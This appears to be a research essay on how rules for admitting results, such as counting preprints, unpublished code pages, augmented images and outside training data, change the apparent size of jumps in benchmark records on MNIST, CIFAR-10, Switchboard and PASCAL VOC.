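The 2012 step amounts to four images. At the average rate of improvement from 1998 to 2011, that is 0.2 years of progress on the raw error rate and 1.2 years on the log scale. The 2003 step is much larger, at 3.6 and 5.0 years of progress at the average rate from 1998 to 2002.

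There is a better case for a discontinuity in 2011, when the new record had eight fewer misclassified test images than the old one. Between 2003 and 2010 the record had moved only from 0.40% to 0.35%. If a compiler takes those slow years as the trend, the 2011 discontinuity is 10.2 years on the raw scale and 12.6 on the log scale, both above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Starting the trend in 1998 instead gives 1.7 and 3.5 years for the same improvement.

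An unreviewed result splits even this jump into two smaller steps. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, reported 0.31% in March, a score missing from LeCun's table. If it counts, the record fell by four misclassified images in March and by another four later that year. At the slow rate, each step is worth 5.6 years of progress on the raw scale, and the steps are worth 6.4 and 7.2 years on the log scale. All of these figures are below ten years, even before subtracting the time that passed.

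Four images are also too few to show that one system is better than another. If two systems are equally good, each digit that only one of them gets right is equally likely to favour either system. In the most favourable case, the newer system gets four extra digits right and loses none, and the chance of a result at least that lopsided in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. This applies both to the 2012 step and to the one from 0.39% to 0.35%, which Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) call "significantly better" in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They did choose their network properly, by taking the one with the lowest error on separate validation images, and they mention only in passing that its error on the test images had at one point reached 0.32%.

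One laboratory in Lugano set the MNIST records of 2010, 2011 and 2012, so the size of an improvement depends on whether the laboratory's own earlier results count. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports its 0.23% error rate as a 41% improvement over 0.39%, the best result by anyone else. The improvement is 34% over the laboratory's own 0.35% and 15% over its own 0.27%. Only the 15% improvement belongs on a frontier, because 0.27% was the previous record.

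Much of the gain came from averaging the outputs of several networks. The 35 networks that together reached 0.23% error had an average individual error of 0.44%, worse than the single network of 2003. Little room for improvement remained, since Cireşan and colleagues put human error at about 0.2% and found wrong labels among the 23 digits their system missed.

The yearly MNIST record is the same whether results are dated by preprint or by publication. The 0.35% result appeared as a preprint in March 2010 and in a journal at the end of that year. The 0.23% result appeared as a preprint in February 2012 and at a conference in June.

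### The CIFAR-10 results and their dates

CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST, and its record moved by whole percentage points instead of hundredths. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, Krizhevsky (2010) lists early scores of 65% accuracy in his master's thesis, 71.0% for Ranzato and Hinton, and 74.5% for Yu and Zhang, which he calls the best published result. The system in this manuscript reached 78.9%. He never published the manuscript at a conference, and its date, August 2010, comes from its file name.

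The best peer-reviewed score for 2011 is Coates and Ng's error of 18.5%, which Cireşan and colleagues cite as the previous state of the art. Cireşan and colleagues cut the error to 11.21% by averaging eight networks, and their preprint went online on 13 February 2012. The remaining results come from Benenson's table. The first is by Snoek and colleagues, who used a program to tune a network's settings, and the others are from the network designs maxout, DropConnect and Network in Network.

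The scores on *cuda-convnet*, the page for the software Krizhevsky used to train convolutional networks on graphics cards, are hard to date. The page lists errors of 13% and 11% but gives no date for either. He opened the project on 29 June 2011, but that does not establish that both scores are from 2011.

According to its list of changes, Krizhevsky added a way of normalising a network's responses across its filters on 13 March 2012. The AlexNet paper later reported that a four-layer network had 13% error on CIFAR-10 without this normalisation and 11% with it. He therefore probably posted the 11% score in March 2012 or later, unless he had used a private version of the code. The 13% score could be older. Cireşan and colleagues do not mention it in February 2012, which may mean that it had not been posted yet, that they had not seen it, or that they did not count web pages.

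In the next table, CVPR is a computer vision conference, and ICML, NIPS and ICLR are machine learning conferences.

| Error (%) | Result | First public | Reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Krizhevsky's thesis | 2009 | none |
| 29.0 | Ranzato and Hinton | 2010 | CVPR, June 2010 |
| 25.5 | Yu and Zhang | 2010 | ICML, June 2010 |
| 21.1 | Krizhevsky's manuscript | August 2010 | none |
| 18.5 | Coates and Ng | 2011 | ICML, mid-2011 |
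| 13 | *cuda-convnet* | June 2011 or later | NIPS, December 2012 |
| 11.21 | Cireşan and colleagues | February 2012 | CVPR, June 2012 |
| 11 | *cuda-convnet* | probably March 2012 or later | NIPS, December 2012 |
| 9.5 | Snoek and colleagues | 2012 | NIPS, December 2012 |
| 9.35 | Maxout | 2013 | ICML, June 2013 |
| 9.32 | DropConnect | 2013 | ICML, June 2013 |
| 8.8 | Network in Network | December 2013 | ICLR, April 2014 |

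Whether the 11% ever held the record is anyone's guess. It is a rounded figure, and 11.21% also rounds to 11.

### Three rules for the same record

A compiler could admit only reviewed papers and date them by conference. A looser rule also admits preprints and dates each result by its earliest version. The loosest rule admits any public result from the day it appeared, and it has three versions here because of the undated scores. The table gives the record error at the end of each year, in per cent, and the size of the 2012 step relative to the rate from 2010 to 2011.

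| Rule | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2012 size in years, raw | 2012 size in years, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers, conference dates | 25.5 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Preprints as well, earliest date | 25.5 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Anything public, both code-page scores in 2012 | 21.1 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Anything public, 13% already in 2011 | 21.1 | 13 | 9.5 | 8.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
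| Anything public, 11% already in 2011 | 21.1 | 11 | 9.5 | 8.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In the first three rows, the largest yearly step is 9 points, in 2012. In the fourth and fifth rows, the largest step is in 2011, at 8.1 and 10.1 points respectively, and progress slows in 2012. The fifth row is unlikely, given the date of the normalisation code, but nothing on the page rules out the fourth.

Using preprint dates instead of conference dates changes very little. Only Network in Network moves to a different year. On a monthly curve, the fall from 18.5% to 11.21% moves from June to February 2012 and remains the largest single step. The step grows by four months because the formula subtracts less waiting time, but this effect is small compared with that of the choice of scale.

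In the third row, the record falls by the same 9 points in 2012 as in the first row, but the size of the supposed break on the raw scale is 2.5 years instead of 0.3. The difference comes from Krizhevsky's unpublished 2010 manuscript, which moves progress that the reviewed record shows in 2011 back to 2010. This lowers the earlier rate from 7 points a year to 2.6, so the same fall looks more surprising. The manuscript affects the size of the break more than all the preprints put together.

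Starting the trend a year earlier undoes this. The loosest rule also admits the 2009 thesis, and with the code-page scores dated to 2012, the rate from 2009 to 2011 is 8.25 points a year. The 2012 step is then 0.1 years on the raw scale and 1.1 years on the log scale, about the same as in the first row. Including 2009 also makes 2010 the year of the largest raw step, at 13.9 points. I would not read much into that, because the first results on a new benchmark often leave easy gains.

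### For and against unreviewed results

The main argument for counting unreviewed work is that a frontier is supposed to show when something became possible. Cireşan and colleagues' system did not improve between the preprint in February 2012 and the conference in June. Other researchers could also start building on the preprint immediately, so its date is the relevant one for explaining what came next.

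Reviewers judge whether a paper's methods are sound, but they seldom rerun the experiments, so a CIFAR-10 score is still the authors' own measurement after review. The code page was in some ways easier to check than a reviewed paper, because each score came with the files needed to train the network again, and Krizhevsky calls the results "replicable" on the CIFAR-10 home page. At least one outsider tried the software. FastML's *object recognition in images with cuda convnet* describes a run that scored 0.8756 on the leaderboard of Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. That is 12.4% error, between the page's two figures.

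Unreviewed work can change without leaving a trace. Krizhevsky could have replaced a score on his page at any time, and the list of changes covers only the code. In July 2012, after a user reported it, he fixed a bug that had produced wrong gradients near the edges of images. The page doesn't show whether the fix changed any scores. Preprints are safer because the archive keeps dated versions, but a revised preprint may report a better score than the first version did. A compiler who gives the final score the first version's date dates the record too early.

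The date on a loose file can also be later than the result it supports. An editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:MNIST database* noticed that the article's entry for 0.21% cited a set of network weights on Google Drive with a timestamp of November 2016. The DropConnect paper had reached the same score in 2013, so using the file's timestamp would have dated the record three years too late.

People still read Krizhevsky's 2010 manuscript partly because he went on to build AlexNet. Other manuscripts from that year, with better or worse claims, may have disappeared. In practice, "anything public" means anything public that somebody kept, which is likely to favour work that later turned out to matter.

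A compiler working years later can admit only results that eventually passed review but date each from its first appearance, which nobody could do in 2012. Both code-page scores would qualify through the AlexNet paper, and so would the February preprint, but the 2010 manuscript would not. This seems the best rule for CIFAR-10, provided that the compiler checks that the early version already had the score. The rule can't date the 13% result, whose first appearance remains unknown, so the 2011 record could be either 18.5% or 13%, and the table has to show both.

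### Altered copies of training images

Most of the records above depend on data augmentation, in which researchers train a network on altered copies of the training images. They shift, rotate, stretch or mirror each image and keep its label. For MNIST, Cireşan and colleagues also bent the digits to imitate uncontrolled hand movements. They made new altered copies of the whole training set before every pass, so the network was rarely trained on the same image twice.

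Adding altered copies of the images greatly reduces error. In LeCun's table, a 2006 network has 0.60% error without distorted copies and 0.39% with them. On CIFAR-10, Cireşan and colleagues cut a single network's error from 28% to 20% by adding copies shifted by up to 5%, and by another 3 points with larger shifts, rotation and scaling. The lowest error with *cuda-convnet* is 18% without altered images and 11% with them. That 7-point gap is nearly as large as the drop from 18.5% to 11.21% that made the 2012 preprint famous.

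Excluding altered copies would therefore change both records. Among the entries in LeCun's MNIST table that mention neither distorted nor shifted training images, the record falls from 0.95% in 1998 to 0.63% in 2002, 0.60% in 2006 and 0.52% in 2007, with no further improvement, so the burst of progress from 2010 to 2012 disappears. *Fast, simple and accurate handwritten digit classification by training shallow neural network* (2014) credits DropConnect and other recent training methods with later records on MNIST without augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the best result without altered copies was 18.5% in 2011, and a 2012 preprint on dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, reached 15.6%. The drop in 2012 would be about 3 points instead of 9.

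The altered copies shouldn't count as extra training data. They contain no new photographs or labels, and anyone who has the benchmark can make them. ImageNet's organisers in effect took the same view, since they listed AlexNet's 16.4% among results that used only the supplied data, even though the team had trained on altered copies.

Augmentation does bring in outside knowledge, though, such as the fact that a mirrored picture of a frog still shows a frog. Cireşan and colleagues rotated ones and sevens less than the other digits because the two look alike. A network would otherwise have to learn this from the images, and the knowledge is part of the method, much like a hand-designed feature. LeCun's practice of marking results that used distorted images is good because it lets readers who prefer the stricter record compile it.

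Krizhevsky's 2010 manuscript clearly used extra data. Before training on the labelled images, he trained the network on 1.6 million unlabelled photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. By his own count, these included 13.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the network may have seen some of the test images in advance, though without their labels. A rule that allows only supplied data removes the manuscript from the frontier, even if the compiler accepts unreviewed results. The 2010 record then goes back to 25.5%, and if the code-page scores date from 2012, that year's step falls back from 2.5 years to 0.3.

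## Switchboard speech recognition: more training data before the break

Krizhevsky's 2010 manuscript held the CIFAR-10 record only if we allow extra training data. Whether deep learning produced a jump at all in speech recognition also depends on whether we allow it.

Deep networks reached the standard tests of telephone speech in 2011, a year before AlexNet. They made about a third fewer errors than an older kind of system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. But an older system trained on about 2,000 hours had already come within 0.1 points of their error rate on one test set and 1.0 point on another.

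### Wrong words and telephone calls

Speech researchers measure the word error rate. They line up a system's output with a human transcript, in whichever way gives the fewest errors, and compute

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the transcript. Suppose a caller says "I went to the bank today" and the system writes "I went the bank to day". It has left out the first "to", replaced "today" with "to", and added "day", so the error rate is 3/6, or 50%. Added words count as errors, so the rate can go above 100%.

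Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations in American English that researchers have used since the early 1990s. People on the telephone hesitate, repeat themselves and abandon sentences halfway, and the first systems had error rates above 80%. The usual training set has 309 hours of these calls. A later collection, Fisher, added about 2,000 hours of calls in which paid volunteers discussed set topics.

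The test recordings come from evaluations run by NIST. Hub5'00, from the 2000 evaluation, is half Switchboard and half CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. RT03, from 2003, is half Fisher and half Switchboard.

A score on one half of the Hub5'00 test does not belong on the same curve as a score on the whole test. When Microsoft had professional transcribers do the test in 2016, they got 5.9% of the words wrong in the Switchboard half and 11.3% in the CallHome half. In 2014 the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 16.0% for its Deep Speech system on the two halves together. A compiler who mistook that for a Switchboard score would conclude that the field had barely improved since 2011, when the Switchboard record was 16.1%.

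### The part the network replaced

A traditional recogniser looks for the word sequence w that maximises p(x | w) P(w), where x is the recording. The language model supplies P(w), the probability that someone would say those words. The acoustic model supplies p(x | w), the probability that those words would sound like the recording.

The acoustic model cuts the recording into short frames and treats each speech sound as a sequence of three states. A sound changes with the sounds around it, so the model has thousands of states. A hidden Markov model describes how speech moves from one state to the next, and a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions) describes what each state sounds like.

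Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. Their network takes a frame with five neighbours on either side and estimates P(s | x), the probability of each state s given the sound. The recogniser needs p(x | s) instead, and by Bayes' rule

p(x | s) = P(s | x) p(x) / P(s).

The term p(x) is the same for every state, so the system can leave it out and divide the network's output by how common each state is. The hidden Markov model and the language model don't change.

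Yu explains in Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* that researchers had tried neural networks for speech recognition since the 1980s, but Gaussian mixtures outperformed them with discriminative training, which adjusts a model to separate right answers from wrong ones. Seide and colleagues used Gaussian mixtures trained this way for comparison.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) collects the results on both test sets. The table below gives word error rates in per cent. Every system except the last had 309 hours of training speech, and each line marked with a plus adds a change to the line above it.

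| Acoustic model | RT03, Fisher half | Hub5'00, Switchboard half |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4 | 23.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| + neighbouring frames | 25.7 | 22.4 |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| + new state labels for the training frames | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| + smallest weights removed | 18.5 | 16.1 |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, several passes | 18.6 | 17.1 |

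Going from one hidden layer to seven lowered the error by 6.1 and 5.3 points on the two test sets, with the same number of parameters, about 45 million. Depth therefore accounts for most of the gain over the older method. But the plain seven-layer network only tied the 2,000-hour system on one test set and was a point worse on the other. Only the last two refinements put it ahead.

### Two frontiers from the same results

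A strict rule admits only systems trained on the 309 hours. A looser rule admits any amount of training speech.

| Admission rule | Test set | Record before | Record in 2011 | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 309 hours only | RT03, Fisher half | 27.4 | 18.5 | 8.9 | 32% |
| 309 hours only | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 23.6 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 32% |
| Any training data | RT03, Fisher half | 18.6 | 18.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
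| Any training data | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 17.1 | 16.1 | 1.0 | 6% |

Including systems trained on more data improves the pre-2011 record by 8.8 points on the Fisher half and 6.5 on the Switchboard half. It doesn't change the 2011 records, because the deep network trained on 309 hours holds both. The drops in 2011 therefore shrink by the same amounts.

On ImageNet, including entries trained on outside data made the 2012 drop in error larger, because no earlier entry had used any. In speech recognition, however, the older method used extra training data before the newer method did.

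The networks' lack of data was temporary. Hinton and colleagues say the biggest disadvantage of deep networks is that their training is hard to spread over many machines, a problem Gaussian mixtures did not have. Once researchers could train deep networks on 2,000 hours, the looser rule would improve the later record too. Some of the gain from deep learning therefore appears after 2011 on the unrestricted frontier and looks like faster progress instead of a jump.

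### More than extra data

In their summary, Hinton and colleagues label the 2,000-hour results "with more data", but the system that produced them also adapted its models to each speaker, went through the recordings several times and combined several sets of answers. The networks and the 309-hour Gaussian mixtures had none of these advantages.

Systems in the NIST evaluations normally recognized speech in several passes. An early pass narrows the possible word sequences, and later passes choose among them using more detailed models. *The SRI March 2000 Hub-5 Conversational Speech Transcription System* (Stolcke, Bratt and colleagues, 2000) describes the 2000 entry from SRI, a research institute in California, which made four passes.

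IBM's results can be used to estimate how much of the 2,000-hour system's lead came from data. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006) report in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* that increasing the training data from 360 to 2,100 hours lowered the error on all of RT03 from 30.2% to 25.9%, a relative drop of 14%. They attribute about half of that drop to the language model, which learned from the additional transcripts.

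Seide and colleagues' language model had already learned from the transcripts of the 2,000 Fisher hours, so "309 hours" counts only the audio. If more audio cuts the error rate by about 7%, as it did at IBM, it would bring the Gaussian mixtures from 27.4% down to roughly 25.4% on the Fisher half. The remaining 7 points or so, down to 18.6%, would have come from adaptation, repeated passes and combination. This is a rough estimate, since it applies one company's percentage to another's system.

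The successive stages of IBM's own system support it. Every stage used the same 2,100 hours of recordings, yet the error on RT03 fell by 11.9 points. It was 28.0% after the first pass, which used no speaker adaptation, 19.7% and then 17.4% with two adapted models, and 16.1% after a larger language model rescored the candidates and the system chose the final words.

A compiler could reasonably admit the extra recordings but exclude adaptation and combination. The 2011 drop on the Fisher half would then be about 7 points by the same estimate, much closer to the equal-data figure than to 0.1. The same question arises for combined models in language modelling and translation, but few compilers there would attribute the difference to data.

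Other tasks also suggest that the adapted systems were harder to beat. Hinton and colleagues report that deep networks had lower error rates than Gaussian mixtures trained on the same data, both for broadcast news (17.5%, down from 18.8%) and for YouTube videos (47.6%, down from 52.3%). The Gaussian mixtures in both comparisons adapted to the speaker, and the relative reductions in error were 7% and 9%, compared with 32% on Switchboard. The broadcast news experiment used only 50 hours of speech, so adaptation may not be the only reason for the smaller gain. Still, Hinton and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism in which a deep network's layers already remove many of the differences between speakers.

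### The NIST evaluations and the 24% claim

Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Comes of Age* described the 2011 result as a fall from 24% to about 16%. John Platt, a research manager at Microsoft, told the magazine that core speech recognition had been "stuck at about 24% for more than a decade".

The two figures match the 23.6% and 16.1% that Seide and colleagues reported for systems trained on equal data and tested on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00. The NIST evaluations show a different history. The best system in 2002, from Cambridge University, had an error rate of 23.9%. The best in 2003 had 20.4%, and IBM's system had 15.2% in 2004.

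These three scores do not form a proper frontier because NIST used new recordings each time. Chen and colleagues solve part of the problem by running the 2004 system on the 2003 test set, where it scored 16.1%. On the same recordings, the record therefore fell by 4.3 points, or 21%, in a year. The 2004 recordings seem to have been slightly easier, since the same system did 0.9 points better on them. Ignoring the change of test set would have put the drop at 5.2 points.

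A second team, from the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI, made similar progress. Its 2004 system had an error rate of 13.5% on another set of recordings. That was 22.8% lower than the error rate of its 2003 system, which implies an earlier rate of about 17.5%.

So 24% was close to the best score in 2002 but well behind the best in 2004. Platt may have meant something narrower by "core" recognition, such as a single pass with a fixed amount of training speech. Even in that narrower sense, progress had not stopped. Chen and colleagues improved one speaker-adapted model from 20.6% to 19.2% on RT03 by adding a new kind of discriminative training, without changing the data. That is a relative gain of 7%, a little above the 2% to 5% that Platt gives as typical for a clever idea. His claim that a 30% gain from one idea is astounding is better supported.

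The IBM result also casts doubt on the 0.1-point drop in the table above. The 16.1% covers all of RT03, and Chen and colleagues give no separate score for the Fisher half. If the halves have about the same number of words, an error of 18.5% or more on the Fisher half would require 13.7% or less on the other half. That seems unlikely, because most of IBM's training speech came from Fisher. IBM had probably beaten the deep network's 18.5% seven years earlier, in which case the unrestricted record on the Fisher half did not improve in 2011.

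Some older systems also used neural networks. Stolcke, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW*, fed the output of neural networks to Gaussian mixtures as additional measurements of the sound. This lowered their error in the 2004 evaluation from 20.3% to 18.3%. They first expected training the networks on 2,000 hours of speech to take 18 months, but shortened it by using faster software and starting on small portions of the data. The unrestricted frontier before 2011 therefore includes systems with neural networks, but none in which they replaced the Gaussian mixtures.

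### Equal data or any data

Using equal training data isolates the effect of the method. Seide and colleagues kept the training speech, language model and test recordings the same and changed one component, so the 8.9-point improvement can be attributed to that component. In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) reports that the error reduction on Switchboard had by then passed 40% and calls it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. Using equal data also lets groups without thousands of hours of recordings compete. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) still treats the roughly 300 hours of Switchboard as the standard benchmark for comparing network designs.

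The result of the equal-data comparison may hold only for the amount of data chosen. A method that does well with 309 hours might lose its advantage with 3,000. Results from Google's voice input service provide some evidence against this. A deep network trained on 5,870 hours of speech had an error rate of 12.3%, which was 23% lower than the 16.0% of the best Gaussian-mixture system, an older method trained on far more speech.

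The reason to admit results trained on any data, like the reason to admit unreviewed work, is that the frontier should show what was possible at the time. Someone who wanted telephone calls transcribed in 2010 was not bound by the benchmark's fixed training set, so they did not have to accept a 23.6% error rate. The 2,000-hour system would have made about a quarter fewer errors. Computer vision faced a similar choice with the PASCAL VOC detection contest, where outside data eventually mattered a great deal.

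"What was possible" depends on computing time as well as data. SRI's full system took up to 20 minutes to transcribe a minute of speech. NIST had separate categories for systems of different speeds, and IBM's real-time system had an error rate of 19.0% on the 2004 recordings, against 15.2% for a system allowed ten times as long. Hinton and colleagues report that a deep network system could process a second of speech in 210 milliseconds after engineers stored its weights less precisely. Requiring real-time recognition would therefore raise the earlier record error rate and restore part of the 2011 drop.

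Both frontiers are correct, but they support different claims. The equal-data record is evidence that deep networks were a much better acoustic model, while the unrestricted record doesn't support the claim that machines suddenly got much better at transcribing telephone calls in 2011. The blogger srconstantin calls the 2011 result a discontinuity in performance, which is true only of the equal-data record. Platt compares the new system with an equal-data baseline and then wrongly treats that baseline as the state of the art.

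The equal-data comparison is the better evidence of a break in the method, but neither Seide and colleagues nor Hinton and colleagues give a series of earlier single-pass scores with 309 hours of training data. Without an earlier rate of improvement, nobody can convert the 8.9-point drop into years of progress, and a drop of a third could equal four years or fifteen.

### The record from 2011 to 2017

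Researchers kept testing on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00, so its record scores all come from the same recordings. The scores below cover systems with no limits on training data or on combining models.

| Year | Word error rate (%) | System |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 17.1 | Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours |
| 2011 | 16.1 | Seide and colleagues' deep network, 309 hours |
| 2014 | 10.4 | IBM |
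| 2015 | 8.0 | IBM, several networks, 2,000 hours |
| 2016 | 5.9 | Microsoft |
| 2017 | 5.1 | Microsoft |

From 2011 to 2017 the error rate fell by an average of 1.8 points a year, or about 17% a year on the log scale. IBM's 2015 system combined different kinds of networks and used more elaborate language models as well as the larger training set. By then the deep learning systems had most of the advantages that the older systems had in 2011.

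The rate of improvement before 2011 is harder to establish. Hinton and colleagues give no date for the 17.1%, but IBM and its rivals first used the Fisher recordings, which such a system needed, in their 2004 entries. If the score dates from that year, the record error rate fell by less than 1% a year until 2011. Even if it dates from 2009, the record fell by only about 3% a year. On the unrestricted frontier, the jump is small or absent, but the slope still changes sharply.

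However, the pace after 2011 looks ordinary compared with 2003 to 2004. The record error rate on RT03 fell by 21% in that one year, or 4.3 points, which is more than in any single year from 2014 to 2017. Both teams made their gains during EARS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2002 to 2004. IBM estimates that the additional recordings contributed about as much as its new algorithms, and a sixfold increase in training data is hard to repeat every year.

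The slow years came after EARS ended, so they may reflect funding and the supply of recordings as much as the limits of Gaussian mixtures. Extending the earlier period back to 2003 reduces that problem. If the 17.1% is roughly where the field stood in 2004, adding the 21% from 2003 gives an average improvement of about 4% a year from 2003 to 2011. This average is approximate because it combines results from two test sets, but the later pace is more than four times as fast, and combining the test sets can't by itself explain a difference that large.

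## PASCAL VOC object detection: outside data and the end of a competition

On Switchboard, allowing extra training data makes the 2011 jump smaller because older speech systems had already used such data. In object detection, a deep network was the first system to gain much from outside data, so the jump appears only if the admission rule allows it. On the 2010 test set of PASCAL VOC, the main detection benchmark of the time, the record for systems trained only on the supplied data rose from 39.7% in 2013 to 40.4% in 2014. With outside data allowed, the record rose from 40.4% to 53.7%. The annual challenge ended in 2012, so its list of winners does not include the jump.

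### Boxes, overlap and average precision

A classification system says what a photograph shows, while a detection system must also find each object. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, who ran the challenge, set out the rules in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. There are 20 classes, from aeroplanes to potted plants. For each class, a system draws a box around every object it finds and attaches a confidence to each box. A box B is correct if it matches the box G that a human annotator drew closely enough:

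area(B ∩ G) / area(B ∪ G) > 0.5.

This is stricter than it sounds. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far left has an overlap of exactly 0.5 and fails. If a system draws five boxes around the same dog, at least four count as errors.

To score a class, the organisers rank a system's boxes by confidence and work down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's objects that the system has found. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain two cats, and a system's three boxes, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 at the first cat and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or 83%. The headline score is the mean of average precision over the 20 classes.

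Until 2009 the organisers measured precision at only eleven levels of recall, which would give the cat detector 85%. They switched to using every point in 2010. Scores on the 2007 and 2010 test sets would therefore need separate curves even if the images were the same.

The challenge had two detection tracks. Entries in competition 3, or comp3, could train only on the supplied images. In competition 4, or comp4, teams could use data from any source except the test images. The organisers also increased the supplied data from 4,332 training images in 2008 to 11,540 in 2011.

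### Two lists, one frontier

Benenson, whose tables supplied part of the CIFAR-10 record, also collected detection results. His *Detection datasets results* has separate lists for comp3 and comp4. The import log of Eckersley and Nasser's project also has these lists, under the heading "not yet imported". The table gives the best listed score, in per cent, at the end of each year. Results are dated by conference or journal.

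| Test set and rule | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2010, comp3 list | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| VOC 2010, comp4 list | none | none | 33.1 | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| VOC 2010, both lists | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| VOC 2007, comp3 list | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| VOC 2007, both lists | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 59.2 |

The 53.7% came from R-CNN, a Berkeley detector built around AlexNet. R-CNN also scored 58.5% on VOC 2007, where another neural-network detector reached 59.2% later in 2014.

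Comp4 permits outside data but does not require it, so every comp3 result also qualifies, and the frontier under comp4's looser rule has to combine both lists. On the comp4 list alone, the record had risen by 7.3 points in 2013, so R-CNN's 13.3-point gain in 2014 has a size of only 0.8 years. With both lists, the record rose by an average of 1.2 points a year from 2010 to 2013, and the same gain has a size of 10.1 years. That passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which AlexNet missed on every scale. If the shortfall from 100% is treated as an error rate, the size is 11.9 years on the log scale and 14.1 on the reciprocal scale.

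Under the supplied-data rule, the record gained 0.7 points in 2014, less than its earlier yearly average, for a size of −0.3 years.

The figure of 10.1 years depends on including 2011 and 2012 in the trend, although neither list has a new VOC 2010 record for those years. Using only the rise from 2012 to 2013 as the earlier rate would give 2.7 years. The lack of new records in 2011 and 2012 may be partly an artefact of the lists, which depend on what contributors sent in and omit the entry that won the 2012 challenge.

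### A doubtful score from 2012

Benenson's comp3 list for VOC 2007 also includes a score of 43.7% from *Beyond Bounding-Boxes*, a 2012 conference paper by Monroy and Ommer on learning the shapes of objects. The table above leaves it out because it may not be an average over all 20 classes. Benenson lists only one figure for each method, so we can't tell from his page. The researchers who reached 40.5% in 2013 believed they had the best average across classes on this test set, which would be odd if someone had published 43.7% for the same classes a year earlier.

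If the score counts, the comp3 record rises by 7.7 points in 2012, after a gain of 0.6 points the year before, and the formula gives the 2012 jump a size of 11.8 years. The supplied-data record would then have its own "2012 break", from a method that did not draw on AlexNet. R-CNN's jump on VOC 2007 would shrink from 7.0 years to 4.3, using the average rate from 2010 to 2013 in both cases.

Another entry needs checking because the list gives the same 2010 journal article twice, with scores of 29.0% and 35.4%. If the higher score came from a later version of the software, the 2010 record was 29.6%, the earlier rate of progress was nearly twice as high, and the size of R-CNN's jump, excluding the 43.7% result, falls to 3.2 years. Readers would need the per-class scores behind both entries before relying heavily on any VOC 2007 figure.

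### What R-CNN learned from ImageNet

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes how R-CNN works. An existing program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels and passes it through the network, which turns it into 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier for each class scores those numbers. In the final version, a further step adjusts the edges of the box.

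The network has millions of parameters, and the VOC 2007 training images contain only about 13,000 labelled boxes. So Girshick and colleagues first trained it to classify the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs (pre-training), then continued training it on regions from VOC (fine-tuning). Without fine-tuning, when only the final classifiers were trained on VOC, the system scored up to 46.2% on VOC 2007. Regionlets, a hand-designed system, had scored the 41.7% in the table. Fine-tuning raised the score to 54.2%, and the box adjustment raised it to 58.5%.

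A supplied-data rule excludes all of these scores, but it would allow the same network trained on VOC alone. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) compared the two kinds of training in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. *Unsupervised Learning of Edges* (2015) includes a similar test of R-CNN's successor, Fast R-CNN, and *Spatial Cross-Attention Improves Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2022) includes one of the later Faster R-CNN. The scores below are percentages on the VOC 2007 test set.

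| Detector | VOC training images | No pre-training | ImageNet pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | 2007 | 40.7 | 54.1 |
| Fast R-CNN | 2007 | 38.2 | 58.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2007 | 35.9 | 74.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2007 and 2012 | 60.2 | 81.3 |

Trained from scratch on only the 2007 images, none of the three detectors reaches Regionlets' 41.7%. The newest scores lowest, although it scores highest with ImageNet pre-training. Its scores are baseline results from a paper on another topic, so it may not have been tuned for training from scratch. Still, *Mid-level Elements for Object Detection* (2015) supports the general picture, because its system used hand-designed features and performed about as well as convolutional networks under comp3 rules.

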